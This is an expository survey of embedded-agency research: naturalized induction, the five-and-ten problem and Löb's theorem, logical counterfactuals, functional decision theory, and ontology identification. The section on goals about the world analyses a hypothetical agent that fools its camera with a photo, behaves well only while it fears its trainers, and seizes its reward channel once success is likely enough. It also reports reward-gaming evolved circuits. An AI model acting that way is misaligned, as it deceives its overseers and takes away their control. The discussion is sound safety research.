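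Both results assume that an adversary picks the actions. This assumption was necessary because joint AIXI does not satisfy realizability. None of its hypotheses can carry out the maximization that selects its actions, so Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about those actions. In practice, joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. Nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. The positive theorem gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to worlds with randomness, though they leave that question open. They see more promise in reflective AIXI, which widens the class of hypotheses to include the agent itself.

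They set aside approaches that depart further from AIXI, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), which she presents as a formal theory of naturalized induction. The "infra-Bayesian" part replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent judges a plan by the worst case in the set. A hypothesis can then describe some regularities and leave open whatever the agent is too small to model, so the agent's hypotheses need not include a complete and correct description of the world. In the "physicalism" part, a hypothesis describes the physical world and how its state depends on the outputs of programs, without any special channel for the agent's observations. An operation called the bridge transform uses this description to determine which computations the universe is running, and the agent checks whether its own program is among them. Bensinger would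 have the agent learn its bridge from experience, whereas Kosoy derives it from the physical hypothesis by a general rule. That rule is in effect a proposed definition of what it means for a world to embed an algorithm, which was the unresolved point in Soares's first question.

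## Judging what an embedded agent did and could have done

Hutter could define a good agent because he had fixed the agent's inputs and outputs in advance. The matching task for an agent that is part of its environment is to define how well it achieves a set of goals there, which Soares calls the naturalized interaction problem. Legg and Hutter's measure does not solve this problem. Soares considers the measure ill-defined wherever the world does not divide cleanly into agent and environment, and he illustrates this with a small game.

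### The Heating Up game

A box holds ten prizes, and each agent is allowed to take one, which is action P. Action X is to crack the box open and take all ten, which requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but extremely laborious to undo. The box also contains a thermometer, and it destroys itself and the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An overheated agent therefore gets 0 whatever it does, while a cool one gets 1 for P and 10 for X.

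Four simple programs might play the game as follows.

| Program | How it decides | Action | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabber | takes one prize at once | P | low | 1 |
| Lookup | reads the answer to the hash from memory | X | low | 10 |
| Searcher | finds the same answer by a long computation | X | high | 0 |
| Ditherer | starts the long computation, then gives up | P | high | 0 |

Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function from histories of observations to actions. Lookup and Searcher are the same function, so the measure gives them the same score, although Lookup wins ten prizes and Searcher wins none. No choice of environment fixes this, because an environment in their sense receives only the agent's actions and so must give both agents the same reward for X. A reward of 10 is wrong for Searcher, and a reward of 0 is wrong for Lookup. Grabber and Ditherer raise the same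 problem with action P.

A program has no temperature of its own, so heat can't simply be treated as an additional output. Searcher's code might not overheat a different chip. Soares notes that whether a clever agent could compute X without overheating depends on its hardware and its surroundings. Scoring the agent therefore requires first locating it in the world.

### Policies as parts of the world

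Stuart Russell's 1995 theory of bounded optimality partly addresses this problem. A designer chooses a computer and compares the programs that could run on it. Each program gets a short time per turn, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and the computer outputs a default action if the program has not finished. The time limit separates Lookup from Searcher by speed. But the computer is still outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can heat it, slow it down or destroy it.

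Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed that separation in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment but left an unlimited outside device to run the code. On each turn, the agent's current policy proposes its successor, and the environment determines the actual successor, which may differ. No agent that learns from rewards can be best in every environment here, even in the long run, because for every agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

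Their next step was to have the environment run the code as well. The agent is then a string of bits, $\pi_1$, that somebody places in the world, and the world does the rest:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The transition distribution $\rho$ gives the probability that the agent's part of the world will have contents $\pi_t$ next, given everything it has contained so far. The function $u$ assigns a utility to each such history, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on turn $t$. The value of a history is the weighted utility of the next turn plus the value of everything later, averaged over the possible next contents. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the highest-value starting string of at most $\tilde l$ bits, a limit Orseau and Ring interpret as the most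 that programmers are prepared to write. Without the limit, the best starting string might be infinitely long.

They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. An agent that starts this way may need to learn about gliders and avoid them, but it need not represent its goal.

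This measure can score the Heating Up game correctly. Lookup and Searcher are different strings, so a $\rho$ that describes the computer and the thermometer assigns them different futures. But as Soares objected, someone has to supply $\rho$, which means supplying beliefs about the environment. Orseau and Ring write that they lack insight into $\rho$, which they equate with the universe we live in.

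Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection, that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. In the game, the length limit affects whether this designer can give the agent the answer. If the answer to the hash is a patternless string of 256 bits and the limit is 200, no permitted program can store it. If the limit is 1,000 and $\rho$ describes the box exactly, the optimal policy is a version of Lookup, and the maximization over starting strings has already reversed the hash, the only difficult part of the game.

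Orseau and Ring accept part of this. In their framework, only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, and the programmers are part of the environment too. They leave open where the agent's boundary lies and what makes it the same agent later. They also avoid the problem of self-reference, because their method calculates the value of every candidate and picks the best, whether or not it can reason about itself.

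### Finding the agent and its alternatives

A designer can compare programs before installing one, but an agent that is already running must compare actions, only one of which its program will take. Judging whether it chose well requires knowing which part of the world is the agent and what else that part could have done.

Searcher won no prizes. How far it fell short of what it could have done depends on where we draw the agent's boundary and what we allow to vary. If the agent is a controller that could have run different code on the same chip, it could have won one prize. If the agent also includes a cooling fan, it might have turned up the fan and won ten. If the agent is the code exactly as written, running on that chip, it could not have done anything else, so it did not fall short.

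In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) set aside which actions are available and asked how to evaluate each one. They found both standard theories of choice unsatisfactory. One of them, causal decision theory, evaluates an action by what it causes. Its usual formal version represents causes and effects as a graph, with the agent's action as a single node. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows into this node, sets the node to that action and works out what follows.

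In the Heating Up game, the heat comes from the computation that leads to the action. Cutting the arrows separates X from that computation, so the agent seems to get ten prizes without doing the computation. A more detailed graph could show the transistors and their heat, but then the action would no longer be a single node. Soares and Fallenstein think some graph could probably represent overheating, but they do not know how to construct it.

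Evidential decision theory, which joint AIXI follows, uses ordinary conditional probability instead. But an agent that knows its own program may know that it will not take action $A$, so that $P(A)=0$ and

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Conditional probability is therefore undefined for exactly the actions the agent rejects. Logic avoids the division by zero, because "if $A$, then $B$" has a truth value even when $A$ is false, but logic introduces a stranger problem.

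### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. A wiki entry, *5-and-10*, informally describes how it might go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the five. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it concludes that five dollars must be more than ten and that it should take the five.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that agents that reason by formal proof are open to this kind of error. In the example, the agent checks a proof it receives from outside and acts on it if it is valid. Checking doesn't protect the agent, because a malicious proof searcher can mislead it with a valid proof. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein considered the rule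 in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft that an agent takes an action only after proving that it achieves the agent's goal. If the agent's theory proves that it will not take an action, the theory also proves that taking it would achieve the goal, because a false statement implies everything.

The full problem depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal theories such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can encode statements about the theory's own proofs. If $\Box P$ stands for "$P$ has a proof", then

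$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if the theory proves $\Box P \to P$, meaning that $P is true if the theory proves it, then the theory proves $P$. A consistent theory can therefore prove $\Box P \to P$ only for statements that it proves anyway, so even a sound theory cannot prove this for every statement. This limit is also the source of the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor.

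To see why the theorem holds, assume that the theory proves $\Box P \to P$. Gödel's method gives a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ has a proof, then $P$". Suppose that $S$ has a proof. The theory then proves "if $S$ has a proof, then $P$", and by checking the proof of $S$ it also proves that $S$ has one. It therefore proves $P$, and $P$ is true by the initial assumption. This shows that if $S$ has a proof, then $P$, which is equivalent to $S$. The theory can carry out this whole argument, so it proves $S$. It then also proves that $S$ has a proof, and therefore proves $P$.

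Demski and Garrabrant present the five-and-ten problem as two short programs, an agent $A$ and a universe $U$, each containing a description of the other.

```
A() :=
  Search for proofs of sentences of the form
    "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
  If the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
  Otherwise, return 10

U() :=
  If A() = 10, return 10
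  If A() = 5, return 5
```

The universe returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long but fixed time searching for a proof that compares the two amounts. If it proves that taking the five pays more, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. We would expect the search to fail, because five dollars is less than ten. But let $P$ be the sentence "if $A() = 5$ then $U() = 5$, and if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$".

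1. Suppose that a proof of $P$ exists and is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The sentence has $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, so $x > y$, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. The agent does not return 10. The second half of $P$ starts from a false condition, so it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 only trace what two known programs do, so the agent's theory can prove them.
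7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves $P$. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

The search has a limit, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The agent always takes the five if its search is long enough, so thinking for longer does not correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", but it contains no error. Since the agent does not take the ten, "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the ten, it gets ten" are both true. Ordinary implication therefore does not provide the logical counterfactual the agent needs, which is a statement of what would happen if its program gave an output that it provably does not give.

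The program above is biased because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it does not. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs comparing the two actions, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. This agent takes the ten, because the proof that the ten is worth more is very short. But if the universe is an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof barely changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

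*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a proof-based version of updateless decision theory that avoids this with a better search procedure. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with ten dollars. A proof that taking the five yields ten dollars would have to come from a proof that the agent does not take the five. But if the agent found such a proof, it would take the five, and the theory it uses for its proofs would be inconsistent. So as long as that theory is consistent, the agent takes the ten. If it tests the ten first, it immediately finds the proof that taking the ten yields ten dollars. It may then be provable that the agent does not take the five, but this is harmless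 because the agent already has the best outcome.

This protection works only when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The theory proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. If the procedure tests Med before High, it wrongly recommends Med. The procedure therefore cannot serve as the general method for judging agents that the naturalized interaction problem requires. Soares and Fallenstein also wonder whether it means anything to ask what such a program could have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

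### Uncertainty and exploration

A real agent never knows its hardware perfectly, so it might always assign some probability to every action. This avoids division by zero, but the resulting expectations may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and a damaged agent goes on to lose 100 through other mistakes, then the agent's expected total given that it goes right is −90. It therefore goes left for 5, although it would get 10 if it went right with its circuits intact. This happens whether the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Uncertainty does not remove spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons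 about that case.

Experience might correct these beliefs, but only if the agent tries the actions it has rejected. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, studied the five-and-ten problem with a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. This agent may never learn to take the ten, because a bet on what happens if it does is void when it takes the five. A trader who predicts disaster from taking the ten therefore loses no money while the agent keeps taking the five. A commenter, cousin_it, replied that agents with unlimited power to search for proofs do not have this problem, so the fault may lie in the approximation.

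Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take each action with some small probability. If it plays similar games often enough, it sometimes takes the ten and learns that the ten pays more. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The logical counterpart is the "chicken rule". A participant in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* illustrates it with an agent that takes the ten as soon as it proves that it will take the five. A consistent theory then cannot prove in advance which bill the agent will take.

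But a random action may have different effects from the same action done habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer cannot foresee a theft that results from a random draw, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. If the job pays 100 and the loot is worth 50, an exploratory theft brings in 150 and honest work brings in 100, so the agent learns that stealing is more profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that steals regularly, so such an agent would get nothing.

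Forcing an agent to explore can also be too dangerous. Demski's later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, points out that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. He would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. But that agent may never test a mistaken belief that a harmless action is disastrous.

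### Are counterfactuals only the modeller's invention?

An outside observer can easily see that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suspect this is because anyone who considers replacing one agent with another has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, and so has a function that gives the result of every action. The agent has no such function. So perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals, and people invent them when they set up a decision problem.

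A commenter under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the five-and-ten problem arises only because researchers used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and that nobody should be surprised that this has limits. This seems right as a diagnosis of the proof, but it does not give the agent a counterfactual "if" to use instead, and the cosmic-ray case causes trouble without any logical "if".

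Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective does not explain how people decide. Someone who knows that she will take the ten may have strange beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the five. She still concludes that taking the five would be worse, and she takes the ten. The formal agents have equally strange beliefs about the action they reject, but that action is actually the better one. People seem to do something that the formal models leave out.

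### Copies and predictors

The world contains one agent-shaped piece in the five-and-ten problem but several in Newcomblike problems, which are named after a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices. These pieces can include copies of the agent or predictors that have studied it.

The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist assigns a fixed probability $p$ to the other program cooperating, so cooperating has an expected value of $2p$ and defecting $2p + 1$. Defection is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so both programs defect and get 1. But the programs are identical, so they cannot act differently. If each treats its decision as determining both actions, both cooperate and get 2. Many decision theorists still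 defend defection, because neither program's choice causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein think a program that expects to meet its copy should cooperate.

The resemblance need not be perfect. If the opponent does the same as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI's own programmers could be such an opponent, since they know its design well enough to predict what it will do.

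These calculations use conditional probability, as evidential decision theory does, but Soares and Fallenstein show that predictors can exploit that theory. In their example, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on request. She sends the request, with a full explanation, only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because it reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million.

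But paying has no effect on the scandal. An agent that would pay receives the request 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. Causal reasoning gives the right answer here but, in Soares and Fallenstein's view, the wrong one against the twin. A satisfactory theory has to treat the twin's action as changing with the agent's and the scandal as fixed, so it needs a way to identify everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure.

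Exploration works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice, and a predictor can also undo some of this benefit by telling the agent what it will do. An accurate predictor can't announce its prediction to an agent that always does the opposite, but if the agent would fulfil some predictions, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of those to announce. The agent can defend itself by choosing in advance how to respond to each prediction, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory.

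Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise they get nothing. The person knows that the agent can simulate her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

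### Proposals for logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein consider extending the causal graph by giving every algorithm its own node, with arrows to each physical process that runs it. Changing the agent's node would then change the twin's action but not the scandal. To draw this graph, someone would have to start from a description of the world in terms of particles and recognize the agent's algorithm even if the twin's code is in another programming language or deliberately obscure. The graph must also show how a change in one algorithm affects others that merely correlate with it, and nobody has a general rule for this.

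Functional decision theory starts from the same intuition. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision function would have the best results (Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 2020). Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), require the agent to imagine changes in all and only the things that depend on that output. They concede that this involves reasoning about logical impossibilities, and they consider having the agent imagine running a different program instead, which involves no contradiction. But a predictor has studied the program the agent actually runs. To keep the prediction in line with the imagined action, the agent must again suppose that this program gives an output it does not give.

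Yudkowsky and Soares call the remaining difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", and they hope that agents need to answer only a limited class of questions about how others would respond. That hope may be reasonable, but the technical part is most of what an embedded agent lacks. *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* observes that proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) explain little about what it means for an agent to employ a decision algorithm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a journal, which then rejected it. He thinks their account is wrong, and he published his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why it has gained little support among academic philosophers.

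In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong avoids impossible worlds by making a causal model of the world and changing parts of it to get consistent counterfactuals. For a deterministic agent, this means first erasing some of what one knows about it, because someone who knows both the agent and its environment completely will usually find only one action consistent with the problem, as acknowledged in a discussion in *clarifying logical counterfactuals*. What to erase is an open question. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, forgetting the agent's program but not the twin's gives causal decision theory's answer, which is to defect, while forgetting both together favors cooperating.

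Demski's proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* responds to a harder case, the Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and its theory of arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing gives −10. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing is good, so its theory is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if crossing provably gives −10, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing gives −10. The agent therefore never crosses, although crossing is safe if its theory is consistent. Proof-based agents that solve the five-and-ten problem fail here, and so do agents that use conditional probability.

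Demski, following his colleague Sam Eisenstat, takes probability theory as a model. Its axioms determine which sets of beliefs fit together, but not what anyone should believe about a particular event. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise let an agent expect many different things from an action, subject to a few constraints. One is that if $B$ would lead to $A$, and $B$ happens, then $A$ happens too, so an agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. Under such a theory, the agent can expect crossing to be worth 10 even while supposing it has proved the opposite. Crossing in spite of the proof then no longer shows that arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll argument fails.

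But Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on. He concludes that the two should agree in every real situation, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other, so that they can differ in hypothetical situations such as the one in the troll argument. An agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10 satisfies this condition.

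He wrote that he had regarded the problem as "mostly settled" for about a year but had not yet constructed a theory of this kind. The theory would need constraints strong enough to make the two sets of expectations converge as the agent learns, but weak enough that a proof about an action does not determine what the agent expects from that action. The proposal also does not cover problems in which an agent does better by sticking to a plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

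## Goals about the world and not about observations

Even a complete theory of counterfactuals would not settle which outcomes an agent should prefer. Hutter's agent takes its preferences from a reward signal, which is part of what it observes. Soares argues that most goals cannot be expressed this way. People who want money, efficient flight paths or flourishing human beings care about what happens in the world, whether or not a sensor records it.

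### Rewards for what the camera shows

Soares grants the dualistic assumptions for this argument, so the agent has a clean boundary and known inputs. Its input is a video stream, and it gets a reward only while the video shows smiling human faces. Presumably its designers want it to make people happy. But an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure is extremely good at finding whatever earns the most reward. It will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there. This fulfills the goal the agent was given, because its reward depends only on the video.

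People can watch the agent and cut its reward whenever it interferes with the camera, and Soares accepts that this may work for a time. But the punishments fit two different rules: that interference lowers the reward, and that people who notice interference lower the reward. An agent with a good model of its trainers will come to favour the second. Both rules lead to good behaviour as long as the trainers control the reward, but the second gives the agent no reason to avoid a plan that would permanently take this control from the trainers, because nobody can punish such a plan once it has succeeded.

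For example, an agent with 1,000 turns left might earn 0.6 per turn by behaving well and 1 per turn after seizing the reward channel. If it tries to seize the channel and fails, its trainers give it nothing from then on. Good behaviour yields 600 and an attempt with probability $p$ of success yields an average of $1{,}000p$, so the agent behaves well until $p$ exceeds 60%. If the trainers resume normal rewards 100 turns after a failed attempt, the threshold falls to about 13%. In both cases, the trainers see only good behaviour while the agent's chance of success is below the threshold.

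This argument assumes that the agent maximizes its total future reward, looks far ahead, has a model of the world that includes its trainers and its own wiring, and can eventually find a plan that works. A system that repeats whatever was rewarded in the past need not do any of this. Soares's argument is about agents that score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure, and such agents have these abilities almost by definition. So the argument is stronger as an objection to the measure than as a prediction about a particular machine.

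Better sensors would make deception harder. But Soares points out that the agent pursues the intended goal only if achieving it is the easiest way to get the reward, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that. His example of an unforeseen shortcut comes from Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best-scoring designs, then varies and recombines them. The task was to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. The algorithm had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A computer set up each candidate as a physical circuit and sampled its output for two milliseconds. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so to get evolution started the score also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

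Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They used the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Even some of the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

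The experiment supports Soares's point that a search can find ways to score well that its designers never considered, as trained AI systems now sometimes do. It is weaker evidence about agents that take control of their reward channels, because evolution had no model of the laboratory and no plan, and the score explicitly rewarded amplification.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial solution. Engineers could build into the agent a box that observes events and issues rewards. If the agent tries to maximize the box's future output, it has a reason to tamper with the box. The agent can instead use the current box to score each plan's expected outcome. A plan to rewire the box then gets no credit for the rewards the rewired box would issue. Daniel Dewey, who proposed this design in 2011, called such an agent an observation-utility maximizer.

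This removes the motive to corrupt the evaluator, but not necessarily the motive to fool the camera. If the box evaluates only the video that the agent expects to receive, the photograph of smiling faces still gets the highest score. To do better, the box has to evaluate the agent's model of what is causing the video.

### Where are the atoms?

An ontology is the set of things that a model or a goal uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, within a model, the things that a goal refers to. Soares considers it the last step in specifying what an embedded agent has to do. To avoid philosophical questions about human goals, he assumes that the agent's goal is to make diamond, which looks completely objective. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

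Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds that a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. This definition still includes a little too much, because the central atom of neopentane, a gas, bonds to four other carbon atoms and so counts as diamond. This hardly matters, since only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond.

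In Hutter's framework, a possible world is a program, and its history is the record of the agent's actions and observations. To score the agent, one can feed the recorded actions into the program and inspect its memory at each step. The memory contains a long string of symbols, and someone has to specify which of them represent carbon atoms.

One program might keep a list of atoms. For a molecule of neopentane, the first entry would be "type 6, bonded to entries 2, 3, 4 and 5". Entries 2 to 5 would also be type 6 (carbon), each bonded to entry 1 and to three entries of type 1 (hydrogen). A short routine could search the list, find one carbon atom with four carbon neighbours, and give the molecule a score of 100 over 100 steps.

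Another program might predict the same video without keeping a list, by dividing space into a fine grid and storing the density of electrons in every cell. The molecule would still be represented, but the routine would find no entries of type 6 and return zero. A third program might keep the list in a scrambled form. All three print the same bits, so we cannot tell from the agent's observations which format its best hypothesis uses. A program's output has to match the camera's data, so we know in advance what it means, but that is not true of anything else in the program's memory.

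*Ontology identification*, another article from Arbital, describes an extreme case in which a program might predict the agent's data by simulating a universe where an advanced civilization evolves and works out what the agent will see next. Counting the real diamonds would then require decoding that universe, finding the civilization, and searching its thoughts for something like the concept of diamond.

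### The same goal after a discovery in physics

A tempting solution is to allow only hypotheses in a known format. In the article's example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so their routine can count the diamonds in every hypothesis.

The agent then gets data from the real world that no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms can explain. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses include any. Its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It gives no value to the diamonds we could show it, because they contain none of the classical carbon atoms its goal refers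 to.

Allowing quantum-mechanical hypotheses brings back the original question in a harder form. A quantum state assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement of the particles. It contains no list of atoms with a definite number of neighbours, so somebody has to specify which patterns in the complex numbers count as a nucleus with six protons and how much sharing of electrons makes a bond. They also have to decide how to count an atom that has four carbon neighbours only in arrangements that carry 70% of the weight. It could count as 0.7 of an atom, as a whole one, or not at all.

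Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, just as a model of atoms contains something that corresponds to water. But he warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. For an ordinary diamond, any sensible rule gives about the same count. But an agent that maximizes the count will look for whatever scores highest under the rule, which may be something its designers never considered. On Arbital, any precise definition is acceptable as long as nothing other than diamond unexpectedly scores best, which is a demanding condition.

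Some edge cases are questions about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether they wanted carbon-14. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts that make up a human mind. Rewriting "person" in terms of those parts decides the question, even if nobody meant to.

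The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to find them in its model. If it learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem again.

### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute, studied a small version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc noted that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to its percepts, which stay the same when its model changes. But he rejected this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

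De Blanc translates states of the new model into states of the old one and uses the old utilities. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so the translation $\varphi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ gives the utility of each old state, the new utility function is $U \circ \varphi$.

To find a good map, he considers models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has a table $T^x$ for every action $x$, with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ with the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. The method also uses a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. It looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

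$$\sum_x \big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi)\big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the last two terms that does not fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows his description in words.) The function $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first term compares two ways of predicting what an action does in the new model. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the current state into the old model, predicts there, and translates the result back. The second term does the same for the old model, and the last two compare what the agent should expect to sense.

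De Blanc's example is an agent that believes its corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The table gives the best result of ten runs, and includes a second, graded goal to show how the method handles intermediate values.

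| Place in new model | Counterpart in old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old places are worth 0, 2, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as hoped. But the translation is only approximate, because no map can make a corridor of four places behave exactly like one of five. In the new model, a step to the right from place 3 leads to place 4. Translating place 3 into the old model, taking the step there and translating back gives place 4 a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%.

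De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It assumes the agent's senses and actions stay the same, and the program found several solutions that were only locally optimal. The method matches states by how they behave, so if two old states behave alike but differ in value, it can't determine which new state should inherit which value. It also doesn't help with carbon-14, which the old goal doesn't cover.

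### Models at several levels

An agent much smaller than its world cannot model everything in terms of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that it needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs, and a way to move between levels. For example, an engineer thinks about wings when she calculates an aeroplane's lift and about atoms when she chooses an alloy. She also has to know when the simpler model is no longer good enough.

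Standard probability theory gives little guidance on how to combine models at different levels of detail. Such models do not match perfectly and may contradict each other. This is often harmless, because the high-level model is understood to be an approximation. But if a rule of thumb implies that a bridge will hold a forty-tonne lorry and a detailed calculation implies that it will collapse at thirty, one of them needs correcting. *Ontology identification* reports that nobody has proposed a formal account of probability with multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

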